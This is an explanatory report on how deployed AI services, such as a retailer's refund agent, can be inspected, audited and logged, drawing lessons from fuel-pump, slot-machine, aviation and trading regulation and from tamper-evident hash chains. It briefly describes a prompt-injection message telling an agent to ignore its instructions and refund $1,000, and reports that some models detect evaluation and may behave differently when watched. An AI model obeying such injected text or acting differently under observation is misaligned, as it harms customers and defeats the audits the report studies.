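# Inspection and audit of deployed AI services: what logs, inspections and fixed procedures can assure

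## What does it mean to inspect or audit an AI service?

Inspection and audit are ways of finding out whether a system does what its operator claims, on behalf of people who cannot check for themselves. Motorists and gamblers, for example, rely on someone else to keep records, test the fuel pump or gaming machine against a requirement, and follow a set procedure when it fails. Users of AI services are in a similar position. They want assurance, which means justified confidence, based on evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true.

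An AI service is a model together with its instructions, filters, tools and servers, offered to users as one system. The provider, which builds or serves the model, usually shares control of the service with a deployer, which uses the model in its own product or decisions. For example, a shop that uses an AI company's model to answer customers is a deployer.

### The parts of an AI service

The model is only one part of an AI service, though in everyday speech "the AI" tends to mean the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found no consistent distinction between "AI model" and "AI system". It proposes defining a model as a set of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) plus the architecture that determines how a computer applies them. A system, under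 the proposed definition, is one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects everything. The European Union's AI Act similarly states that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own".

On this definition, much of what shapes an answer lies outside the model. The deployer writes instructions in advance, called the system prompt, which the software supplies in every conversation out of the user's sight. *AISPA* (2026), a proposal for auditing such prompts, accepts that companies have partly legitimate reasons to keep them private, but warns that a developer can configure even a well-aligned model to act against its users. Two services may differ by a single sentence of instructions. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (2026) tested auditing methods on 100 versions of one model, half of which had one added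 sentence telling the model to prefer natural, time-tested approaches when giving advice. A further test used 120 versions of another model, some of which could search only a fictional company's public documents. The rest were in breach only because the deployer had also connected them to restricted finance or personnel files.

Filters screen inputs and outputs. Tools let the model look things up or take actions. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) cites earlier experiments which found that models choose a tool more often when its description is longer or more flattering. The service also depends on servers and the software that directs traffic to them. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) lists the routing policy, which decides which model or server handles a request, among the settings of this layer.

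Many services also keep a memory of each user. Hagar tested its effect by asking six models about the 2026 US midterm elections, over 3,000 trials. With the question and search results unchanged, a stored note that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three cited sources.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system. As a warning, the paper describes the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The maker had updated and deployed control software without adequate review and without training pilots to counter its errors. Faults of this kind arise between components, so testing each component alone can miss them.

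### Logs, inspections, audits and fixed procedures

A log is a record, made at the time, of what a service received, did and returned, and which version and settings it used. Some laws now require one. A good log lets someone reconstruct a single case months later, but it does not establish that the decision in that case was right, and it omits anything the software failed to capture.

Inspection is a direct check of a system, or of a sample of its work, against a stated requirement. Under the international definition, which NIST's *inspection* entry adapts for forensic science, the requirement can be detailed, or it can be general and call for professional judgement. "Refund unopened goods within 30 days" is a detailed requirement, while two inspectors may reasonably disagree about whether a system meets a general one such as "treat customers fairly". With either kind, the finding covers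 only the items the inspector examined, at the time of the examination, and any wider conclusion is an inference.

An audit is a systematic examination of whether a system or organisation meets stated criteria, and it ends in a reported conclusion. The standard definition in the EU Agency for Railways' *Audit* adds that auditors must not be responsible for what they audit. An auditor can ask about things that no sample of outputs would show, such as who may edit the system prompt and who reviews the edits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or company. Audits also differ in how much they accept without checking. An organisation can pass an audit of its controls and still make bad individual decisions.

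Fixed procedures are steps that people or software must carry out the same way each time, such as a release check, a rollback to an earlier version or an incident report. They make an organisation's conduct predictable and leave records that an auditor can check. But a completed checklist shows only that someone completed it, and whoever wrote the steps had to guess what might go wrong.

People use "inspection", "audit" and "assurance" loosely. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's entry for *audit* counts inspection and testing as forms of audit. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "assurance" rather than "audit" for a continuing process of improvement, because "audit" suggests occasional visits after something has gone wrong.

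### Checks before release and checks in use

Before release, a tester controls the test conditions. She can write 500 refund requests with known right answers, run them repeatedly, and hold the service back if it does badly. But she cannot reproduce all the ways the public will use the service. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that such tests mostly take place in controlled settings and miss the variety of real use.

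Checks in use begin once a system is at least partly operational. Rao and colleagues sort them into six kinds, which check whether the service still works as intended, runs reliably across its infrastructure, is transparent to its users, resists attack and misuse, complies with rules, and has good effects at large scale. A service can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a refund agent could run without interruption while wrongly refusing refunds.

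Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, note that the correct outcome of a real case may become known late or never. If an AI service wrongly refuses a customer a refund, for example, she may give up, and the company's data will not show that the refusal was a mistake. The paper concludes that auditing should estimate the risk that a system is violating a requirement, state the uncertainty, and keep updating the estimate as the system changes.

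### One refund request

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to decide 100,000 refund requests a day. An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses the steps of a task and calls tools to carry them out. If an inspector visits once a year, the agent makes about 36.5 million decisions between visits.

Refund approval is a realistic task for an agent. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives it as an example of work that suits agents, because it involves judgement and exceptions that conventional rule-based software handles badly. An inspector would find these decisions much harder to check than decisions settled by a rule.

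A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for $40 back. Filters screen the message first. In OpenAI's example, several filters together are meant to stop a message that tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. The software then assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive: the system prompt with the refund policy, the customer's message, and perhaps a stored note about earlier claims. The model outputs a call to a tool that looks up the order. After receiving the result, it produces a second response, which calls another tool to issue the refund. For a large sum, OpenAI advises handing the decision to a person. Finally, the customer gets a reply.

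| Step | Record the retailer can make | What an inspector could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Request arrives | Message, account, time | Whether every request received has an entry in the log |
| Filters screen it | Each filter's verdict and version | Honest requests that a filter blocked |
| Software assembles the context | The complete text sent to the model | Whether the instructions match the published refund policy |
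| Model responds | Output, settings, model name | Whether the same request gets the same decision when repeated |
| Tool issues the refund | Amount, account, result, errors | The payment ledger, which a separate system keeps |
| Customer gets a reply | Reply text, any human sign-off | Whether the reply matches what the agent did |

The payment ledger is a useful check on the log because the agent's software does not write it. If the two disagree, one of them is wrong. The fourth row has no such second source, because the model runs on the provider's servers and the retailer knows only what the provider sends back. Hagar cautions that the model name a customer requests may not always refer to the same underlying model.

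### From inspected cases to all the others

Suppose the inspector draws 2,000 decisions from the past month's log and finds four that break the refund policy. The failure rate, which is the share of cases in which the service does something the requirement forbids, is 0.2% in this sample. The retailer then quotes that rate for the coming year's 36.5 million decisions, which would mean 73,000 wrong ones. Extending the rate from the sample to these unexamined decisions requires six assumptions.

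1. The record is true and complete. If the log omits one decision in a hundred, and half of those are wrong, the year holds another 182,500 errors, more than twice the inspector's total. Gaps need not be sinister. According to OpenAI's *Tracing*, the documentation for its own logging tool, the company builds the record of an agent's work after a turn ends, and gives some details, including the model's name, only "when recorded".

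2. The inspector examined enough cases. Another draw of 2,000 could easily contain two errors or six, and a rare but serious kind of failure might not appear at all.

3. The inspected system is the one running. A company could hand over a test copy, or its routing could send ordinary customers to a cheaper model than the one the inspector saw.

4. Nothing important has changed since. Brundage and colleagues say that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. The requests can change even if the service does not: CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* describes customers who now send agents of their own to return goods and claim refunds, and a sample of letters written by people says little about how the service treats those.

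5. The service behaves the same when nobody is watching. Reading old logs largely avoids this difficulty, since the decisions in them came from ordinary work. Sending in test requests invites it.

6. The requirement captures what matters. In the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, the news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in false positives, that is, in how often the tool wrongly rated people as likely to reoffend. The developer replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. Vadlamani and colleagues use the case to show that analysts can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data when they start from different criteria. The refund inspector faces a smaller version of the problem if the policy covers money paid out wrongly and ignores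 customers wrongly refused.

A larger sample helps only with the second assumption. Two million decisions from a doctored log, or from a version the retailer has since replaced, would not show how the current service behaves, however precise the estimate.

The inference also depends on the inspector, who must be competent and honest. ISO 19011, the international standard for auditing management systems, sets requirements for auditors' competence. Its principles include integrity, due professional care, independence and reliance on evidence, as summarised in iTeh Standards' *Guidelines for auditing management systems*. Competence can require knowing small technical facts. For example, in OpenAI's logging tool, the panel for a tool's result can be empty because the software has stored the response in a different panel, and an inspector who did not know this might report thousands of missing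 results.

### Why the behaviour of an AI service is not fixed

A fuel pump in good condition that delivers an accurate litre at nine in the morning will also deliver one at noon, unless it wears or someone tampers with it. Inspectors can infer less about an AI service's later behaviour from an earlier test, for five reasons.

- Random sampling of outputs. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software usually picks among them partly by chance. If a borderline request has a 3% chance of refusal, an inspector who tries it once will probably see an approval.
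- Sensitivity to context. The decision depends on all the text in front of the model, so two customers with the same broken kettle may get different answers because they described it differently.
- Provider updates. The provider can alter the model, or the way it serves the model, while the retailer changes nothing.
- Memory. Notes from earlier conversations accumulate, and the service that meets a customer in December is working from different text than it was in March.
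- Reactions to being tested. Rao and colleagues report that some models have detected when they were under evaluation, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in ordinary use.

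## Where has inspection of automated systems worked at scale?

Fuel pumps, gaming machines, airliners and trading algorithms have all been routinely inspected in large numbers for years. Trading algorithms are the most similar to AI services because firms rewrite them often, while the other three change little between inspections.

### Fuel pumps and scales

A manufacturer first submits a new design of fuel pump or scale to a measurement authority, which tests it and approves the type. After installation, inspectors test each machine. A seal on the adjusting mechanism, which may be a wire or an electronic counter, shows whether anyone has changed the calibration since the last test. The US code for fuel pumps includes a provision for sealing (NIST, 2023). The standard changes slowly and in public. About once a year, NIST reissues the handbook that contains the code, with amendments that a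 national council on weights and measures has adopted (NIST, 2026).

According to Gas Station Compliance Hub, an unofficial guide for station owners, a US inspector tests a fuel pump by filling a calibrated container until the display shows exactly five gallons, then reading the true volume. The tolerance is six cubic inches either way, about 0.5%, or ten cents on a $20 purchase. Each nozzle is tested separately, and one bad nozzle counts as a violation.

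Inspection intervals vary by state. *Inspection of Retail Gas Pumps in Pennsylvania* (Pennsylvania Department of the Auditor General, 2007) cites a legal duty to inspect every pump once a year. Virginia inspects each device about every 21 months, according to the *Annual Report on the Testing and Inspection Activities* (Virginia Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services, 2025). In Canada, technicians from private firms do much of the work. Measurement Canada, a government agency, evaluates these firms every year and can follow up with its own inspections and audits (Government of Canada, 2014).

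Inspectors in many places can take a fuel pump out of service on the spot. In the first three months of 2008, Washington State's inspectors tested more than 1,800 pumps and tagged 115 out of service, the Tacoma Daily Index (2008) reported. Each pump that passed had a sticker showing drivers when it was last tested. In Canada, the owner of an inaccurate device instead gets a notice and 14 days to repair it. Measurement Canada's *Device inspections and measurement compliance rates* lists 693 such notices in 2025, along with 1,268 warning letters for missed repairs or inspections and 54 fines.

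Published failure rates for fuel pumps differ so much that they can hardly be measuring the same thing. In Canada, 3% of the 135,771 retail fuel devices inspected in 2025 failed. Virginia inspectors checked 89,316 devices, mostly fuel pumps, and rejected 21,549 (24%). The Daily Herald's *Dispensing too much* (2023) put the rate in the Chicago suburbs at 8% and reported that 37 of 102 fuel lines failed at a single station. Places can differ in their tolerances, in how they choose which pumps to inspect and in what they count as a rejection, so a low failure rate is weak evidence that inspectors do a better job.

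An inspector who takes a bad pump out of service stops it from overcharging, but it is harder to establish whether the prospect of inspection keeps other pumps accurate. Canada made periodic inspection compulsory for retail fuel and seven other trades in August 2014. In the debate on the bill, transcribed in openparliament.ca's *Fairness at the Pumps Act* (2010), a member of parliament quoted a compliance rate of 93.11% for retail fuel. The rate was 97% in 2025, but the rise could also be due to better pumps or to the financial penalties introduced by the same law, the Government of Canada's *Fairness at the Pumps Act* (2011).

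Comparing trades is no more conclusive. ISED (2020), the Canadian ministry to which Measurement Canada belongs, found average compliance of 94.3% in the eight trades with compulsory inspection and as low as 53.5% in some others. But this compares an average with the worst result outside the scheme, and the trades use different equipment. In 2025, devices in trades without compulsory intervals passed 93% of the time, better than wholesale fuel (87%) or mining (88%) within the scheme. In Australia, the share of inspected pumps that short-changed customers doubled from 2.4% in 2015–16 to 4.8% in 2017–18. The measurement authority's acting head told carsales, a motoring website, that this happened despite plenty of warning.

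### Gaming machines

An inspector cannot judge a slot machine by playing it. In a game with large, rare jackpots, the result of a $1 spin could plausibly have a standard deviation of $10. She would then need about 3.8 million spins to estimate the average payout to within one cent with 95% confidence.

Regulators therefore have the program examined in depth once, then check that each machine is running it. Nevada's rules, for example, require a machine to pay back in theory at least 75% of the money wagered and its random selection to pass a standard statistical test. The manufacturer submits the software to the regulator or a laboratory, where engineers study the code, calculate the payout from the mathematics of the game, and compute a signature, a short string of characters that a formula derives from the program file. Changing even one character of the program will almost certainly change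 the signature. On the casino floor, an inspector needs only minutes to run a verification tool on the machine and compare the result with the approved signature.

The interval between checks varies. They tend to happen when a casino installs or alters a machine, during unannounced visits, and before the casino pays out a very large jackpot. If the signatures differ, the regulator can order the machine out of play, and the casino risks losing its licence.

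A matching signature is good evidence that the machine holds the approved program. It is difficult to study how far these checks deter tampering, because regulators apply them to practically every legal machine, which leaves no comparison group. A signature also doesn't help if the author rigged the program before the laboratory approved it, as happened in a US lottery. Inspectors can also tamper with machines themselves. In the 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer at Nevada's Gaming Control Board, used his position to alter slot machines so that they paid out when a player inserted coins in a certain sequence.

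### Airliners

Airlines inspect ordinary flights as well as aircraft. An onboard recorder stores hundreds of measurements throughout each flight, such as speed, height and control positions, and software on the ground searches them for values outside set limits. Flights follow a fixed operating procedure. On approach, for example, an aircraft should be at the right speed with its landing gear down by a certain height. If analysts find that landings at one airport are often too fast, they can look for the reason, which may be a late instruction from air traffic control rather than pilot error.

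Flight data monitoring runs continuously and can cover nearly every flight. International standards require operators of larger airliners to have such a programme, while US airlines run theirs voluntarily. Because the data record pilots' own work, airlines generally promise not to punish honest mistakes. US rules also restrict the regulator's use of the data for enforcement, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

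Airlines and aviation authorities have to act on the analysis for it to have any effect. An airline can retrain a crew or take an aircraft out of service, and an aviation authority can ground a whole type, as authorities around the world did in March 2019 after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash.

Fatal accidents have become much rarer over the decades in which flight data analysis spread, but this is only a correlation. Over the same period airlines also acquired more reliable engines, terrain warnings and better simulators, and the airlines most eager to study their own data may already have been the safest. The safety record shows that the whole system works, but not how much flight data analysis contributes.

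### Trading algorithms

A trading algorithm decides the timing, price and size of orders with little or no human intervention. A firm may change its algorithm so often that a yearly inspection of the code would mostly describe software no longer in use. Regulators have responded by setting limits that every version must operate within and steps a firm must follow to change it.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, sets the European Union's rules for algorithmic trading. Before an order leaves the firm, software must check it against limits on price, value, volume and the number of messages sent. Another control must disable the system after a strategy has run a set number of times, until a designated employee switches it back on. The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted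 orders at every exchange. To use this function, the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from.

The firm must also test new algorithms away from its live systems and release them under cautious limits. For every material change, it must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. During trading, the trader and an independent risk function must both monitor the activity, and alerts must be generated within five seconds of an event. The firm must also reconcile its own logs with the records of exchanges, brokers and other partners, in real time where they supply the information in real time.

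The yearly inspection is a self-assessment. The firm's risk managers review its algorithms, controls and compliance and write a validation report. Internal auditors, if the firm has any, examine the report, and senior managers approve it. The review includes a stress test at twice the highest message and trade volumes of the previous six months.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which applies its own version of RTS 6, looked at ten firms for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, but some had out-of-date policies, and some had left parts of RTS 6, such as IT outsourcing, out of their self-assessments. The regulator's staff found these gaps by reading documents and questioning the firms, which suggests that self-assessments need review by someone outside the firm.

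ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, found more mixed results in the EU-wide review of pre-trade controls it organised in 2024, following a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022. RTS 6 had been in force for four years when the crash happened. Most firms had the controls, but ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says that firms often implemented and governed them in divergent ways that were not always robust. In the briefing, which is not binding, ESMA asks for "hard blocks" that a trader cannot override. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested, and says firms should consider testing again after certain changes, including retraining a machine-learning component.

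Both reviews measured whether firms had the controls. Neither was designed to show how many bad orders the controls prevented.

### Knight Capital, 2012

The US market access rule of 2010 requires brokers to maintain controls to prevent erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset financial limits. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify them. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, was subject to this rule when a software error cost it more than $460 million.

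*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), the US securities regulator's order, traces the error back nine years. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once an order was complete, and did not test the function again.

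In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag, or setting, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent employees 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the flag on incoming orders activated the old code on the eighth server. That code kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes.

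Employees could see that something was wrong. The unwanted shares were piling up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen did not display limits, sent no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. Its staff tried to fix the problem while still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made those servers malfunction too.

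Knight had assessed itself under the rule the year before and concluded that it complied. It had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, so it did not discover that the order router lacked some controls. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data in live trading. It fixed that fault but did not consider whether other systems could also send erroneous orders. The certificate that the chief executive signed in March 2012 stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying, a drafting error he did not notice.

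The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have averted the loss. It also found that Knight lacked controls that did not depend on anyone noticing the mistake, such as a comparison of orders entering and leaving the router, and a firm-wide limit that blocked further orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

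The Knight case is poor evidence that trading controls do not work, because the firm lacked several that the rule required. It does count against relying on paperwork for assurance, since Knight had written procedures, periodic reviews and a signed certificate, and none of them could stop an order. Knight lost about $10 million for each minute of faulty trading, which left little time to hold a meeting before acting. In its briefing, ESMA now asks firms to check the running total of the smaller orders against the original order, which is close to the function that Knight had disabled in 2005.

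### Does inspection change conduct?

None of the four regimes offers a clean test of whether inspection improves behavior. Comparisons between inspected and uninspected businesses mislead because inspectors choose where to go. They may visit a factory because it is dangerous, which makes inspection look harmful, or just after a run of accidents that would have ended anyway, which makes inspection look effective. The *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), which concerns US workplace safety inspections, warns that such studies can be highly inaccurate even after statistical adjustment.

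California's safety agency avoided this problem by choosing some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared changes in injuries over time at 409 randomly inspected workplaces and 409 that were eligible but not inspected. All belonged to single-site firms in industries with many injuries, and the data covered 1996 to 2006. Each comparison workplace was in the same industry and region as its inspected counterpart, had at least ten employees and had not been inspected in the previous two years.

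Injury rates fell 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell 26% (interval 8.3% to 51.3%). The researchers detected no loss of jobs or sales, and no effect on firms' survival or credit ratings. The intervals are wide, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

Levine (2012) told Congress that the analysis resembled a clinical trial and that the savings to employers came to billions of dollars a year. The US Department of Labor's review of the study was more cautious. The researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn its random selection, so they built the comparison group themselves. Because inspectors had some discretion, that group may have included some firms that the agency had selected but never inspected. The department therefore classed the design as non-experimental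 and rated the causal evidence "moderate". But it accepted that the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, and was confident that inspection accounted for at least part of the improvement.

The department's reading of the design seems right, and the study is still far stronger evidence than a before-and-after figure for fuel pumps. The study counted injuries through compensation claims, so inspected firms might have reported fewer injuries without having fewer. But if firms had mainly hidden minor injuries, the number of claims should have fallen more than their cost, and the estimates suggest that the cost fell more.

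The California study's result applies only partly to automated systems. After an inspection, an employer can repair a guard rail and train the staff. A company that runs software can also make changes after an inspection, but the software does not respond to the visit itself. The study therefore supports inspecting companies' conduct more directly than it supports testing what their machines do.

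### What the successful regimes have in common

Inspecting fuel pumps is practical because a result stays informative until the next visit, perhaps two years later, and two competent inspectors will read the same volume from the same container. It is also inexpensive. Virginia's programme inspected 89,316 devices with about $3.6 million from the state's general fund, or about $41 per device, even with the programme's other work included. Inspectors take their own readings instead of relying on the station's records, and in many places they can shut off a pump.

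These features suggest five conditions, which the other regimes meet to different degrees.

| Condition | Fuel pumps | Gaming machines | Airliners | Trading algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable object | Sealed meter | Approved program | Operating procedures | Limits around the algorithm |
| Measurable standard | Error in volume | Matching signature | Speed, height and similar limits | Price, size and exposure limits |
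| Cheap test | Minutes per nozzle | Minutes per machine | Software scans each flight | Software checks each order |
| Record outside the operator's control | Inspector's own reading | Laboratory's signature | Partial: the airline holds the routine data | Exchange's record of trades |
| Power to stop | Inspector tags the pump | Regulator orders it out of play | Airline or authority grounds the aircraft | Automatic block, kill function |

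The list comes mostly from regimes that have lasted, so it could include features that accompany success without causing it. The example of airliners suggests that one condition is not always necessary. Airlines hold their own flight data, and this seems to work because both airlines and pilots want to avoid crashes, and pilots have some protection when the data reveal a mistake. An operator that profited from its errors would have less reason to look for them.

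Trading fits the list less well because the algorithm keeps changing. RTS 6 gives inspectors something stable to check instead, such as a price limit. The limit works the same way whichever version of the algorithm produced the order, and an inspector can test it by submitting an order that it should reject. The subject of the inspector's conclusion therefore has to stay fixed, but it can be a limit placed around the system if the system keeps changing.

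But a boundary such as a price limit gives a narrower assurance than a pump test, which checks the pump's whole purpose of delivering the right amount of fuel. A price limit blocks absurd orders but lets through unwise or manipulative ones at normal prices, which is why RTS 6 also requires separate surveillance for market manipulation. A boundary also has to act before the damage builds up. Knight's employees could have disconnected the system at any point in those 45 minutes, but that did not prevent the losses.

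### How the refund agent compares

The refund agent, which handles 100,000 requests a day for a retailer, is not stable enough, because the retailer can freeze its own instructions and tools but the provider controls the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds, as a fuel pump's approval does when its seal is broken. The retailer could let a finding lapse whenever it changes its own instructions, but changes made by the provider may not be visible.

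A rule such as a 30-day limit sets a measurable standard, but deciding whether a kettle arrived cracked takes judgement. The need for judgement also slows testing. Sending the agent a request takes almost no time, but if a person needs five minutes to decide whether each answer was right, reviewing 2,000 cases takes about 167 hours.

When the agent pays a refund, the card company or bank keeps a record that the retailer cannot rewrite, so these payments can be checked about as well as a trading firm's trades. A refusal moves no money, so the card company or bank has no record of it. The only record may be in the retailer's own log, which makes the evidence weakest for wrongly refused refunds, the errors that harm customers. The retailer can disconnect the refund tool at once, but an outside inspector can do so only if a law or contract gives her that power.

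The retailer could copy the trading approach by putting limits in the payment software, where the model cannot change them. Suppose the agent normally approves 60% of requests, at $40 each, spread evenly over the day. It then pays out $100,000 an hour, and the retailer sets an automatic stop at $150,000 an hour. If a fault made the agent approve everything, payments would run at about $167,000 an hour and reach the limit after 54 minutes. If the agent wrongly approved an extra 1% of requests, the retailer would lose $40,000 a day, but payments would never come near the limit. Wrongful refusals would lower the total. An alarm for unusually low payments might catch a sudden wave of them, but somebody would have to read refused requests to find the rest.

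## What should a log record, and how can tampering be detected?

Finding customers whom the refund agent wrongly refused requires reading its log. The log must contain enough to reconstruct each decision, and an inspector must be able to tell whether anyone has altered it.

### What one entry should contain

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle complains four months after the agent refused her request. By then the retailer has rewritten the agent's instructions twice and the provider has released a new model, so nobody can find out what happened by inspecting the current service. The log entry for her request would need these fields.

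| Field | Example | Why an inspector needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Request 48,213 of the day, 14:02:07 | A missing number points to a missing entry |
| Input | All the text the model received, including stored notes | Any part of it may have affected the decision |
| Instructions | System prompt, version 31, in full | The refund policy may have changed since |
| Settings | Randomness setting, length limit, available tools | The same text can lead to different answers under other settings |
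| Model version | Name requested and name returned | A new version may explain a new pattern of refusals |
| Output | Exact text of every response | A second run may produce a different answer |
| Tool calls | Order lookup and its result, any payment reference | These can be compared with the payment ledger |
| Human overrides | Who stepped in, what they saw, what they changed and why | The mistake may have been an employee's |

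A log should record the output even when it also records the input and settings. The agent's answers depend partly on chance, so an inspector who repeats the request can estimate how often the agent would refuse it, but not whether it refused the original request.

The retailer's own software can supply every field except the model version, for which the retailer has to rely on what the provider reports. One possible remedy is attestation, in which hardware provides signed evidence about the software it is running. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar dependence in software that screens job applicants. A company that builds such software on someone else's model is legally responsible for the result, but may struggle to get the technical information it needs to show that it complies.

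It is safer for software to log a refund before paying it, and then log the result. If the software pays first, a crash before it writes the entry leaves a payment with no record. If it logs the intended payment first, a crash leaves an unfinished entry that somebody can investigate.

When a person overrides the system, the log should record more than that person's name. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual records of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss many serious failures in work that people share with AI, such as unclear roles, poor delegation and oversight that nobody properly exercised. For example, a supervisor who approves 400 large refunds in an hour spends an average of nine seconds on each. If the log contains only "approved by supervisor", an auditor cannot tell these approvals from careful review.

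Logs need little storage. At 20 kilobytes an entry, 100,000 requests a day produce 2 gigabytes of logs, or about 730 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk.

### The European Union's logging rules

The AI Act makes logging compulsory for systems it classifies as high-risk. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. A shop's refund agent probably falls outside the category, so the retailer would keep a log by choice or because a contract required it.

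The Act uses "provider" for whoever puts the finished system on the market under its own name. A company that sells a hiring tool built on another company's model is therefore the provider of that tool. The main duties are these:

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
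| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system in use, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, report serious incidents |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance after sale, following a written plan |

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines the events to log by their purpose. The log must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale, and monitor its operation at the deployer. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. For these systems, the log must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Providers of other systems have to decide which events are relevant. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*,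 a guide for engineers, recommends logging each use of the model and its details, partly so that the provider can detect gradual changes in the data or behaviour.

Article 19 requires logs to be kept for at least six months. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must choose a period that suits the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can override it. An inspector who visits once a year might still find that the company has lawfully deleted the first half of the year's log.

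The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties, set out in Articles 12, 19 and 26, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products that EU safety law already covers. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. One reason the amendment gives for the changes is that the technical standards that companies need to comply are late.

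Article 72 is not on the list of postponed provisions, but it will have little to apply to before those dates because the amendment also postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the log required of newer systems.

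Article 12 also does not require that tampering be detectable. A provider could comply by writing entries to a file that its own staff can edit.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Tamper-evident logs rely on hashes, which are short, fixed-length strings computed from a file, like the signatures that inspectors compare on slot machines. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

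The simplest design is a hash chain. With eight entries, it works like this:

1. The software computes the hash of entry 1.
2. It joins that hash to entry 2 and computes the hash of the two together.
3. It continues in the same way up to entry 8, so the final hash depends on all eight entries.
4. The retailer gives the final hash to someone outside its control, such as an auditor.

If an employee later changes entry 3 from "refused" to "approved", the third hash changes, and so does each hash after it, up to the eighth, which no longer matches the auditor's copy. Without step 4 the chain would offer almost no protection, because the employee could quickly recompute all the changed hashes. In the 1990s the company Surety addressed this by printing a weekly hash in the classified advertisements of the *New York Times*, so that altering the record unnoticed would also have required altering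 the copies of the newspaper in libraries.

Checking a single entry in a long chain is laborious. To confirm that entry 3 belongs to the log, the auditor needs every later entry as well, and for the retailer that could mean millions of other customers' requests. A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs:

```
                    root
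              /              \
         H(1-4)              H(5-8)
        /      \            /      \
    H(1-2)   H(3-4)     H(5-6)   H(7-8)
    /   \    /   \      /   \    /   \
   H1   H2  H3   H4    H5   H6  H7   H8
```

Here H3 is the hash of entry 3, H(3-4) is the hash of H3 and H4 joined together, and the root covers all eight entries. Changing entry 3 changes H3, H(3-4), H(1-4) and the root, while the other eleven hashes stay the same. Anyone who kept the old root can see that something has changed.

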